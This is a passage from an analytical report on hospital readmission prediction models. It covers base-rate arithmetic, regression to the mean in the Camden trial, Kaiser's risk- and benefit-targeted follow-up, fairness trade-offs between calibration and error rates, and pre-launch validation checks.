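The three figures together narrow down the base rate. For any model whose flagged groups get steadily riskier as the cut-off rises, the AUC is at least the average of sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is therefore at most 2 × 0.72 − 0.797, or about 64%. The base rate follows from:

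base-rate odds = odds of return among flagged patients × (1 − specificity) / sensitivity

With a specificity of 64%, this gives odds of 0.27 × 0.36 / 0.797 = 0.12, or a base rate of about 11%. A lower specificity implies a higher base rate, up to 21.3%, where flagging would be no better than chance. If scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients who return and for those who don't, the base rate is about 15%.

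That would be normal for all adult inpatients. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that the earlier version of Epic's model had a similar positive predictive value, 21.7% to 24.8%, for all patients at three other hospitals.

Epic's figures could also describe heart failure patients scored after discharge. The hospital's newer model does this daily for patients who were in hospital during the previous 30 days. *Implementing a Predictive Model to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Gasga, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the newer model has an AUC of 0.73, a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 19%. The same bell-curve calculation gives a base rate of about 10%, even though all the patients have heart failure. This may be because many scores come from late in the 30 days,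 when most of the readmission risk has passed. The simpler explanation for Epic's figures is that they describe all inpatients, but either way they don't show how often heart failure patients flagged at discharge are readmitted.

In August 2024, the hospital switched to its own gradient-boosted model with 49 inputs, including social factors that Epic's model lacked. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net* reports an equivalent AUC and a better positive predictive value, but the published value is 19%, lower than Epic's 21.3%. That figure may come from an earlier version of the model, since Gasga and colleagues give the number of inputs as 42 in one place and 47 in another. The cut-offs and patients may also differ, so these figures can't show whether the social inputs helped. The program's published results end in 2023, so they don't cover the new model.

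A model trained on patients who already receive follow-up can also underestimate their risk without it. Gasga and colleagues describe a model that uses data from August 2019 to March 2024, when the program was under way. If follow-up lowered some patients' risk from 40% to 25%, the model would predict 25% for similar patients. It could then rank them below others whom follow-up doesn't help, and they might lose the support that had kept their risk down.

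### Regression to the mean and the Camden trial

San Francisco's results depend on a comparison over time, which can make a useless program look successful. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 40% chance of a hospital stay in any six months, and nothing about their health or care changes. About 400 will have a stay in the first six months. If a program then enrolls those 400, about 160 will have a stay in the next six months. The share with a stay falls from 100% to 40% even though the program did nothing.

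People chosen because of an unusually bad period tend to do better afterwards, since chance was part of what made the period bad. This effect, called regression to the mean, is a particular danger for programs that enroll frequent hospital users.

The Camden Coalition, a healthcare organization in New Jersey, ran a well-known program of this kind. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the program or usual care. All had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months and had at least two chronic conditions, along with other problems such as homelessness, drug use or a lack of social support. The Coalition chose them by their history and circumstances, without a risk model, and excluded uninsured people.

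On average, patients in this intensive program received 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, and staff went with them to 2.5 medical appointments. Within 180 days, 62.3% of them were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. Both rates were about 38 percentage points lower than in the six months before enrollment, when everyone had been in hospital because that was a condition of entry. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore suggested that the program had cut admissions, even though the drop was about as large without it.

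The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is possible. The 95% confidence interval for the program's effect runs from 6.0 points fewer readmissions to 7.6 points more. A 5% relative reduction, as in the example of 100 places, would be only 3 points here, and the trial was too small to detect it. Help also came late for many patients. Only 28% had both a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven, although over a third of 30-day readmissions typically happen in the first week. According to AJMC's *Study Dissects Camden Coalition Results to Pinpoint Disconnect*, a later analysis found that the program improved care coordination.

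Some patients may have benefited more than others. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, used information from before randomization to predict who would take an active part in the program. Among the fifth of patients most likely to do so, 19.0% of the program group and 31.2% of the control group were readmitted within 30 days. Among the other four fifths, the difference works out to about 1 percentage point. The patients most likely to take an active part had fewer earlier admissions than the others and were less often homeless.

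If this is right, the heaviest users of hospitals benefited least. But the subset has only 156 patients, and Yang and colleagues tested several outcomes in ever smaller subsets, which makes a chance finding more likely. Some of the researchers also work for the Camden Coalition. A new trial would have to confirm the result before a hospital used it to choose patients.

Regression to the mean can affect a whole hospital too. San Francisco's heart failure readmission rate peaked at 33% in 2018, the highest of any safety-net hospital in the state, and the program began that year. The award application reports a 13-point fall, from 33% to 20%, but the averages for the periods before and after the program differ by only 4 points. Much of the larger figure comes from comparing a peak with the latest low value. The five comparison hospitals help rule out statewide trends, but the hospital that starts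 with the worst rate is the most likely to improve by chance. The researchers say they can't rule out regression to the mean, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the hospital's rate had been well above the others' for several years.

A control period before the program starts can help reveal this effect. *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a Dutch trial in people who use a lot of care, includes a control period of two to eight months, during which the researchers expect care use to fall on its own.

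### Kaiser's tests of risk and predicted benefit

Kaiser introduced its Transitions Program at 21 hospitals between January 2016 and May 2017, and used a risk score to assign patients to it. Patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death was at least 25% got a call within two days, an early visit to their doctor and weekly calls for a month. Those at 45% or above got more frequent calls.

In *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, Marafino, Escobar and colleagues estimated the program's effect in two ways. One was to subtract the change in readmissions among patients below the 25% cut-off from the change among those above it. This was possible because Kaiser could also calculate scores for patients discharged before the program existed. By this method, readmissions fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0–3.1), with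 no change in deaths.

The study also compared patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it, who should be nearly identical apart from the program. This comparison showed a similar fall in readmissions, of 2.7 points, and a fall in deaths of 0.7 points. The study wasn't randomized, but its two methods have different weaknesses and gave nearly the same result, which is good evidence that follow-up assigned by a risk score can prevent some readmissions.

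Kaiser's researchers then asked whether other patients would have gained more. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, used a causal forest, a variant of the random forest. An ordinary tree splits patients into groups with different risks, whereas a causal tree looks for groups in which the program's effect differs. Within each final group, the estimate is:

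effect = readmission rate with the program − readmission rate without it

The estimate for a group is right only if the group includes both patients who were in the program and patients who were not, and the two are otherwise comparable. Nobody below the 25% cut-off had been in the program, so the estimates for them depend on data from higher-risk patients who share some of their characteristics. Marafino and colleagues defend this on the grounds that no single input dominates the risk score, but the estimates are still extrapolations.

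The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a predicted risk of about 15% to 35% and approached zero at higher risks. For some of the sickest heart failure patients, the program seemed to raise the chance of readmission by up to 2.5 percentage points. This increase may not reflect harm, because a nurse who hears worrying symptoms on the phone may rightly send the patient back to the hospital.

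Patients below the cut-off made up 83% of stays and 63% of readmissions, so there seemed to be a lot to gain from including them. The researchers estimated what would happen if Kaiser chose the patients with the largest predicted benefit within each risk band.

| Who gets follow-up | Places per year | Readmissions averted per year | Places per readmission averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,246 | 33 |
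| Top 10% by predicted benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| Top 20% by predicted benefit | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% by predicted benefit | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new approach could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions, but that would require more than twice as many places. With about the same number of places, the estimated number of prevented readmissions doubles.

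Kaiser tested the idea in 2022, in the randomized evaluation that Marafino, Plimier and colleagues describe. It used a simpler method to estimate each patient's benefit, taking the difference between the predictions of two regressions, one for patients in the program and one for patients outside it. The researchers selected 9,959 patients at 19 hospitals who had a predicted risk below 25% and a high predicted benefit, and randomly assigned them to the program or usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the program group and 8.2% of the usual-care group returned, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

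Taken at face value, the program prevented one readmission for every 200 places, compared with one for every 13 to 23 in the earlier estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 fewer readmissions per 100 patients to 0.6 more, whereas the earlier estimates implied at least 4 fewer. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier estimates included some high-risk patients. Case managers also overrode some of the trial's assignments, which dilutes the effect. But a separate analysis of the patients most likely to follow their assignment gave a similar result, so the 2020 estimates were probably far too optimistic about low-risk patients.

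The trial report puts more weight on a comparison over time. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions fell from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it. The program can't have caused much of this drop, because only half of the patients were assigned to it during the trial and it lowered their readmissions by about 6%. That would have reduced the overall ratio by about 3%, but the ratio fell by 19%. After the trial, Kaiser offered the program to all eligible patients, and the ratio was 0.81, no lower than during the trial.

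Kaiser's results therefore don't support moving places from high-risk to low-risk patients. The program averted about 2.5 readmissions per 100 places among patients above the cut-off and 0.5 per 100 among the low-risk patients with the highest predicted benefit. Only the second figure comes from a randomized trial, so the real gap may be smaller. Within the group above the cut-off, patients at 30% risk may still gain more than patients at 60%, as the causal forest suggested. No trial at Kaiser has compared choosing patients by risk with choosing them by predicted benefit.

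Predictions of benefit are also hard to check. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* describes a method that pairs each treated patient with a similar untreated one. A pair's observed benefit is 1 if only the untreated patient had the bad outcome, −1 if only the treated patient did, and 0 otherwise. Researchers can compare the average over many pairs with the predicted benefit. In the paper's example of a lifestyle program to prevent diabetes, a causal forest did not perform significantly better than a risk-based model. The test data contained only 617 patients, fewer than a hospital would need to detect a modest difference.

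Cheaper forms of follow-up could reduce the need to choose which patients receive it. In *Scaling care coordination through digital engagement*, Polovneff, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested digital contact after discharge in a stepped-wedge trial, a design in which groups of patients or clinics start the program at different, randomly chosen times. They expected digital contact to reduce readmissions among low-risk patients and to supplement staff's phone calls for the rest.

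Trials like these are still unusual. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, found 21 studies of AI tools, with outcomes too varied to combine. Some of the studies only estimated or predicted their outcomes. Kaiser's results may not apply to safety-net hospitals. Only about 7% of the patients in its trial had Medicaid, and Kaiser's members all have insurance and access to its clinics.

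### Whether anything works in safety-net hospitals

*Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net* states that a meta-analysis of 57 interventions found none that reduced readmissions in safety-net settings. If that were true, a safety-net hospital would have little reason to buy a risk score, because it would have no effective intervention to offer the patients the score flagged.

The article's reference for this claim is a 2016 meta-analysis of controlled trials of programs that help heart failure patients take their medication. It found that the programs reduced the odds of readmission by 21% (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.71–0.89) and mortality by 11%. Its abstract doesn't mention safety-net hospitals. The reference may be a mistake, or the intended claim may have been that none of the successful trials took place in a safety-net hospital. That would fit the article's next remark,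 that researchers test few interventions there, but it would not amount to 57 failures.

Evidence from patients with low incomes is mixed. The Camden trial, in which 45% of patients had Medicaid as their main insurance, found no benefit. *Transitional Care Cut Hospital Readmissions* found fewer readmissions among North Carolina Medicaid patients who received help after discharge than among those who received usual care. Patients apparently weren't assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from who accepted the help.

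Community health workers, who help patients with practical and social problems, are another option. *Effects of a Standardized Community Health Worker Intervention on Health Care Utilization* (Vasan, 2025) cites three randomized trials of one such program in Philadelphia, including one at federally funded clinics for people with low incomes. The program saved more money than it cost in these trials, but that doesn't show that it reduced 30-day readmissions.

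Gasga and colleagues report that San Francisco's health system is introducing the decision-support tool and the local model to outpatient care in a randomized stepped-wedge trial, which will measure prescriptions, readmissions and deaths. The trial could show whether the tool and model together work for safety-net patients. To find out what the model's score adds, the researchers would also need a group of clinics that use the tool without the score.

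## How follow-up places are divided between groups

A hospital that offers follow-up to high-risk patients needs a rule for assigning places based on risk scores. It can use a fixed threshold like Kaiser's, for example by calling every patient with a predicted risk of at least 20%. Or it can rank patients by score and offer places to those at highest risk first until none are left, much as San Francisco's Heart Team did.

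If a hospital calls every patient above a risk threshold, a patient's chance of a call doesn't depend on who else is in the hospital, but the number of calls varies. Po and colleagues chose cut-offs that put 15% of their 2017 patients in the second-highest of four risk tiers, but the same cut-offs put 17.7% of the 2018 patients there. Reviewing everyone in that tier would have meant about 580 more reviews than planned. Ranking patients by risk and calling a fixed number keeps the workload constant, but a patient with a 25% risk may get a call in a quiet week and not in a busy one.

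### When one hospital's scores are all too low

The choice of rule matters more when the scores are wrong. If an imported model understates every safety-net patient's odds of readmission by a factor of 1.60, as in the earlier example of correcting for a higher base rate, a patient with a true risk of 22.1% gets a score of 15%.

In the invented table below, an academic and a safety-net hospital have identical high-risk patients, but the model's scores are correct only at the academic hospital. All other patients at both hospitals have a much lower risk.

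| Patients | True risk | Score | Threshold of 20% | Each hospital's own top 200 | Top 400 on a shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 academic | 40% | 40% | Place | Place | Place |
| 100 academic | 30% | 30% | Place | Place | Place |
| 100 academic | 22.1% | 22.1% | Place | None | Place |
| 100 safety-net | 40% | 29.4% | Place | Place | Place |
| 100 safety-net | 30% | 21.1% | Place | Place | None |
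| 100 safety-net | 22.1% | 15% | None | None | None |

If each hospital ranks its own patients, the error does no harm, because the safety-net hospital's patients are still in the right order. With the threshold, 100 of its patients lose a place that identical patients at the academic hospital get. Anyone at the safety-net hospital with a true risk between 20% and 28.6% misses out.

A shared list, which a health system might use if one team of nurses makes calls for several hospitals, is worse than the threshold. The academic hospital gets 300 of the 400 places, although correct scores would give each hospital 200. The calls also reach about 132 of the patients who will return, instead of 140. Correcting the safety-net hospital's average predicted risk would fix both the threshold and the shared list.

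### When the errors differ between groups

Suppose that all 600 patients in the table are at one hospital, and that the model understates risk only for those without insurance. The hospital's list then puts insured patients with a 22.1% risk ahead of uninsured patients with a 30% risk, so the insured patients get calls first. Correcting the hospital's average doesn't help, because it leaves the order unchanged. The hospital needs a separate correction for each group, or inputs that capture what the model is missing. It also needs complete readmission data, since readmissions to other hospitals can go uncounted more often in one group than in another.

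*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, a 2025 study of a model that predicts emergency visits and hospitalizations, found errors of this kind. The model greatly overestimated risk in general because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. For hospitalizations, it overestimated risk less for African American and Hispanic patients than for White patients, which the researchers describe as slightly better calibration. But on a ranked list, this difference would put African American and Hispanic patients at a disadvantage, because White patients' more inflated scores would move them up the list.

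### Calibration and error rates

A model is calibrated by group if its predicted risks are right within each group, for example among Black patients and among White patients. A different way to compare groups is by their error rates:

- The false negative rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the model did not flag, or 1 minus the sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of patients who did not return but whom the model flagged, or 1 minus the specificity.

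A hospital usually can't have both calibration and equal error rates across groups. In an invented example, every patient has a true readmission risk of either 10% or 30%, the model predicts each patient's risk correctly, and the hospital flags everyone at 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk (readmissions) | 800 (80) | 500 (50) |
| Patients at 30% risk (readmissions) | 200 (60) | 500 (150) |
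| Base rate | 14% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 57% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 44% |

The model misses more than half of the readmissions in group A and a quarter of those in group B, even though every predicted risk is correct. The rates differ because group A has more low-risk patients, who account for most of its readmissions. To lower group A's false negative rate to 25%, the hospital would have to call 450 of that group's patients with a 10% risk. It could instead raise group B's rate to 57%, but it would then have to stop calling about 214 of that group's patients with a 30% risk.

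Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that links these quantities. The paper is about predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates (p), they must differ in at least one error rate.

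Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that doesn't depend on a cut-off. Let S₁ be the average score of a group's patients who return and S₀ the average score of those who don't. The average score of the whole group is p × S₁ + (1 − p) × S₀. If the scores are calibrated, this average equals the base rate:

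p = p × S₁ + (1 − p) × S₀

Rearranging gives:

p / (1 − p) = S₀ / (1 − S₁)

If S₀ and S₁ are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where S₀ is 0, S₁ is 1 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Readmission models are far from perfect, so a hospital whose groups have clearly different base rates has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

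### Maryland and Florida

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared error rates in 10.6 million discharges from 2016 to 2019. In Maryland, 11.1% of White patients and 12.8% of Black patients were readmitted. In Florida, the figures were 13.9% and 17.1%. Patients from the lowest-income quarter of ZIP codes were also readmitted more often than other patients (12.7% compared with 10.6% in Maryland, and 16.0% compared with 13.6% in Florida).

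The researchers tested two scores, LACE with its usual cut-off of 10 and a version of HOSPITAL without hemoglobin and sodium, which the state data lack. They also tested Medicare's hospital-wide model on general medical patients, first with its published weights and then with weights retrained on half of those patients in each state. In the table, the first number in each pair is for White or higher-income patients, and the second is for Black or low-income patients.

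| Model and state | False negative rate by race | False negative rate by income | False positive rate by race | False positive rate by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72%, 63% | 71%, 65% | 11%, 16% | 11%, 15% |
| LACE, Florida | 71%, 60% | 70%, 64% | 12%, 18% | 12%, 16% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75%, 69% | 75%, 69% | 10%, 12% | 10%, 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71%, 59% | 71%, 64% | 12%, 14% | 11%, 14% |
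| Medicare as published, Maryland | 34%, 24% | 32%, 26% | 43%, 54% | 45%, 51% |
| Medicare as published, Florida | 47%, 28% | 44%, 38% | 34%, 47% | 35%, 40% |
| Medicare retrained, Maryland | 31%, 26% | 30%, 27% | 31%, 35% | 31%, 35% |
| Medicare retrained, Florida | 41%, 28% | 40%, 35% | 30%, 38% | 31%, 34% |

Medicare's model misses fewer readmissions than the two scores mainly because the researchers set a much lower cut-off for it. With its published weights, it flagged about half of the Maryland patients, while LACE flagged 14%.

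In every row, the model missed a larger share of readmissions among White and higher-income patients, and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black and low-income patients. The researchers suggest that White and higher-income patients may return to hospital when their risk is not high, while Black and low-income patients may put off care they need. They can't test this with their data. A simpler explanation is that Black and low-income patients more often have high scores, as in group B of the invented example. That would produce the same pattern even if all the groups used hospitals in the same way.

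Flagged Black patients were at least as likely to return as flagged White patients, so calls to them would not be wasted more often, despite their higher false positive rates. Calculations from the study's other figures show that for LACE, about 24% of flagged White patients and 25% of flagged Black patients returned in Maryland, compared with 27% and 32% in Florida. For HOSPITAL, the figures were 24% and 28% in Maryland, and 29% and 38% in Florida. If a hospital equalized the false negative rates without adding places, it would move places from Black patients to White patients.

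Retraining Medicare's model raised its AUC from 0.66 to 0.74 in Maryland and from 0.65 to 0.69 in Florida. It also narrowed the gaps between groups. The racial gap in false negative rates fell from 10 percentage points to 5 in Maryland, and from about 18 to 13 in Florida. Some of this narrowing may be due to the new cut-offs the researchers chose after retraining.

The average predictions are better evidence that retraining helped. With the published weights, the average predicted risk for Black patients in Florida was only 0.7 points higher than for White patients. Retraining widened this gap to 3.0 points, close to the 3.2-point gap in actual readmission rates. Correcting only the average would have widened it from 0.7 to about 1 point. Retraining helped less with the predicted gap by income, which rose from 0.2 to 1.1 points, while the actual gap was 2.4. These comparisons are rough because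 the actual rates cover all patients, while the predictions cover only medical patients.

The study also reports better calibration for White and higher-income patients, based on Brier scores, which normally measure the squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes. But the reported scores match the share of patients the model misclassified in each group, so they were probably calculated from yes-or-no flags rather than predicted risks. If so, they provide no separate evidence about calibration.

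Racial gaps in error rates shrank as a hospital's share of Black patients rose, and they reversed for LACE and HOSPITAL in Florida hospitals where more than half of patients were Black. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, White and Black patients had similar readmission rates, both above the state average. Equal readmission rates make equal error rates easier to achieve. A safety-net hospital where nearly everyone is at high risk could therefore find no gap between groups even if the model underestimated everyone's risk.

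### Few recent audits

There are few published results by group for readmission models in daily use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) examined earlier external validations of LACE, HOSPITAL and two other readmission models, and found that none compared Black and White patients. Outside readmission, *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and found that none reported a fairness measure.

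More recent evidence comes mostly from models that hospitals have not put into use. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of four models of readmission after colorectal cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. AUC and both error rates differed significantly between racial groups for all four, but the models passed the "four-fifths rule" for Black patients compared with White patients. The rule, which comes from US employment law, requires the share of favorable predictions in one group to be within roughly 80% to 125% of the share in another. It doesn't test whether the predictions are right, so an inaccurate model can pass, and differences in risk between groups can make an accurate one fail.

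Discharge destination is worth checking as well as race and income. Po and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.825 for patients going home but only 0.539 for those going to a care facility. Ranking the facility patients by its scores would be little better than choosing among them at random, a problem that can't be seen in the model's high overall AUC.

### Choosing what to predict

A model can be well calibrated in every group and still direct help to the wrong people if it predicts the wrong outcome. The best-known example is a historical one from a year-round care program, rather than from follow-up after discharge. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that health systems used to find patients with complex needs. The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a stand-in for need.

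The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

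Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the cut-off for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

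To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs.

| What the model predicts | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
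| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. The paper's better-known rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the model was trying to predict, so no real model could be expected to match it. The 26.7% is a better guide to how much changing the predicted outcome can raise the share.

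Doctors' judgment corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost. This removed 84% of the excess in chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) later found the same pattern with a different statistical measure. High-risk Black and White patients differed when the model predicted costs, but there was no detectable difference when it predicted chronic conditions.

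Readmission is probably a better stand-in for need than total cost, since patients don't score higher for having had years of expensive outpatient care. But a patient counts as readmitted only if she gets to a hospital and the hospital admits her. Someone who needs care but stays home because she fears the bill isn't counted, so a model trained on readmissions would rate people like her as low risk.

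### Equal errors, calibrated risk, or need

The argument for equal false negative rates is that patients who will be readmitted should have the same chance of help, whatever their group. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) gives the example of emergency departments, where similar rates would help ensure that no group is wrongly sent home more often than another. A high false negative rate in one group can also mean that the model lacks the information needed to identify that group's high-risk patients.

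False positives matter less in assigning follow-up places than in the courts. Chouldechova is mainly concerned with defendants who get a harsher penalty because of a high score, but notes that in some programs a high score brings a benefit. A patient flagged by mistake gets an unnecessary phone call. The mistake mainly harms the hospital and the patient who would otherwise have had the place.

The main objection to equalizing error rates is that a group's error rates depend on how many low-risk patients it has, as well as on how well the model works. Equalizing them can mean passing over a patient with a 30% risk to call one with a 10% risk. If risks are calibrated within each group, staff can treat two patients with the same score alike. For a given number of calls, ranking patients by well-informed, calibrated risks also reaches the most patients who would be readmitted. Calibration by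 group is therefore the better starting point for a readmission program.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that high-risk patients get follow-up. Suppose a hospital has very little data on its uninsured patients, so its model gives all of them a risk of 18%, their true average. The model is calibrated, but with a threshold of 20% none of them gets a call, including those whose real risk is 40%. The false negative rate for uninsured patients would be 100%. This is a good reason to measure that rate even if the hospital doesn't try to equalize it across groups.

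Some would go further and give follow-up places according to need, even where past data predict few readmissions. Medicare offers a partial precedent. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) used data on 4.4 million people to test changes to Medicare's formula for basing payments on patients' expected costs. Two methods met higher spending targets for minority racial and ethnic groups without worsening the payment system's overall fit. But these targets were for whole groups. To choose individual patients, a hospital would need a measure of need that doesn't depend on how thoroughly doctors have recorded each patient's illnesses.

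Allocation by benefit has the most direct justification, because the purpose of a call is to prevent harm. But as Kaiser's trial showed, the estimates of benefit are still too unreliable to decide individual places. They also cover only the program as it currently runs. If nurses can't reach patients who have no phone, the estimated benefit for those patients will be close to zero, and a hospital that ranks by benefit will stop trying to call them. An outreach worker who visits shelters might help them a great deal, but the hospital will have no data on that until it sends one. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) makes the related point that enrollment depends on contact, trust and language, so even an equal division of places can leave some groups with less help.

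## Checks to complete before the score allocates follow-up

Before a hospital uses a score to allocate follow-up places, it needs to know that the score works for its own patients and that staff can act on it. Nine checks cover this, ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that the hospital can find a faulty input in a few days of chart reading rather than after six months of live testing.

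Two published documents cover some of these checks. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about a prediction model, such as how they handled missing data and who is meant to use the model, but it warns against using the list to judge a model's quality. To judge quality, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) offers 18 questions about how researchers tested a model. An assessor uses the answers to rate the risk that the results are biased, and separately rates how well the patients, inputs and outcome match the intended use. The paper recommends the tool to anyone deciding whether to put a model into practice, among others.

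Neither document is a law, and neither sets a minimum AUC or a maximum calibration error, so the pass marks in the table are suggestions. A hospital can change them to suit its size and program, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

| Check | Published guidance | Suggested pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision and capacity | Collins and colleagues: state the purpose, patients and users | One sentence names the patients, the moment, the help and the number of funded places | Go no further until it does |
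| 2. Inputs | Moons and colleagues: same definition for everyone, available in time | No unexplained mismatch in 100 charts | Fix the extraction, or drop the input and refit |
| 3. Outcome | Moons and colleagues: suitable definition, same for everyone | Readmission rate within 1 point of an independent count | Rebuild the outcome and repeat any analysis that used it |
| 4. Past local patients | Both: enough patients; AUC, calibration and net benefit | 95% interval for observed/predicted readmissions lies between 0.8 and 1.25 | Correct the model and test it on different patients |
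| 5. Groups | Collins and colleagues: results for key groups, with intervals | Same range in every group large enough to test | Correct that group's risks, or keep current practice for it |
| 6. Simple rules and current practice | Moons and colleagues: net benefit, but no required comparison | Higher net benefit than the best simple rule | Use the simple rule |
| 7. Silent run | No formal guideline | 98% of eligible patients scored before discharge, and check 4 passed again | Repair the fault and restart the run |
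| 8. Rehearsal | Po and colleagues: measure workload and overrides | Staff reach 80% of flagged patients within two days | Change the workflow or offer fewer places |
| 9. Owner and stopping rule | Often recommended, rarely studied | A named person can switch the score off the same day | Do not launch |

### The decision, the inputs and the outcome

A usable statement of the decision might be "On the day of discharge, the ward nurse offers a phone call within two days to the 200 highest-risk patients in every 1,000 adults going home from the medical wards." This specifies when the score must be ready and which patients to include in the tests. The choice of patients can affect the test results considerably. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* reports AUCs of 0.716 to 0.760 for Epic's earlier model among all patients at three hospitals, but 0.676 to 0.695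 among general medicine patients.

The number of places determines how much each one can achieve. Rearranging the earlier formula for readmissions averted gives:

places per readmission averted = 1 / (positive predictive value × relative reduction in risk)

Alkayali and colleagues calculated how many follow-up places the Mayo Clinic would need to avert one readmission, assuming follow-up reduces readmissions by 20%. With places for 5% of discharges, 74.3% of the chosen patients would be readmitted without follow-up, and the clinic would need 6.7 places per readmission averted. With places for 20% of discharges, only 43.1% would be readmitted without follow-up, and it would need 11.6. Most hospitals should expect less benefit per place. A model with a positive predictive value of 30% would require 16.7 places at the same 20% reduction, and Kaiser's program needed about 40.

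The case for using a score is also much weaker if a hospital's nurses can't call until day eight. Among the 5% of Mayo patients with the highest predicted risk for the first week, 58% returned in that week. Among the 5% with the highest predicted risk for the second week, only 16% returned in that week.

For the input check, staff write down each input's definition, time window, unit, source and rule for missing values at both hospitals. They then recalculate the inputs by hand from patients' charts. Doing this before launch could catch an error like the one in the emergency-visit count. If 100 charts show no mismatch, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

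Staff should also compare how often each value occurs at the two hospitals, a comparison that Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report. In Taiwan, Po and colleagues found that a field apparently meant for earlier readmissions was blank in 99.9% of records, and they left it out. Software that treated a blank as "none" would have shown no earlier readmissions for nearly every patient, without producing an error message.

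Inputs must also be available when the hospital calculates the score. Leaving out later information may reduce performance only slightly. *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* used the score calculated closest to four hours after a patient's arrival, and the loss of AUC for readmission was trivial compared with using the best data available afterwards. If an input fails the check, the hospital should repair the extraction before correcting any predicted risks, because a correction based on faulty data will be wrong once the extraction is fixed.

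The outcome also needs checking. Po and colleagues had previously reported a readmission rate of 9.7%, but when they audited the raw data, they found that this covered only days 15 to 30 and that the full rate was 20.8%. They rebuilt the outcome and repeated every later analysis. The old denominator also seems to have included patients who died in hospital, since dividing the 4,071 late readmissions by all 41,935 discharges gives 9.7%, while leaving out the deaths gives 9.9%.

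Counting readmissions by day after discharge would reveal this kind of error. At the Mayo Clinic, 68% of 30-day readmissions happened in the first 14 days, and the corrected figure for Taiwan was 52%, so a dataset with none in the first two weeks can't be right. The audit should also cover planned returns, deaths and readmissions to other hospitals.

### How many past patients are enough

The hospital next applies the unchanged model to its own recent discharges, leaving out any it used to correct the model. Suppose it has 1,000, of whom 185 were readmitted. The margin of error for the readmission rate is:

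1.96 × √(0.185 × 0.815 / 1,000) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

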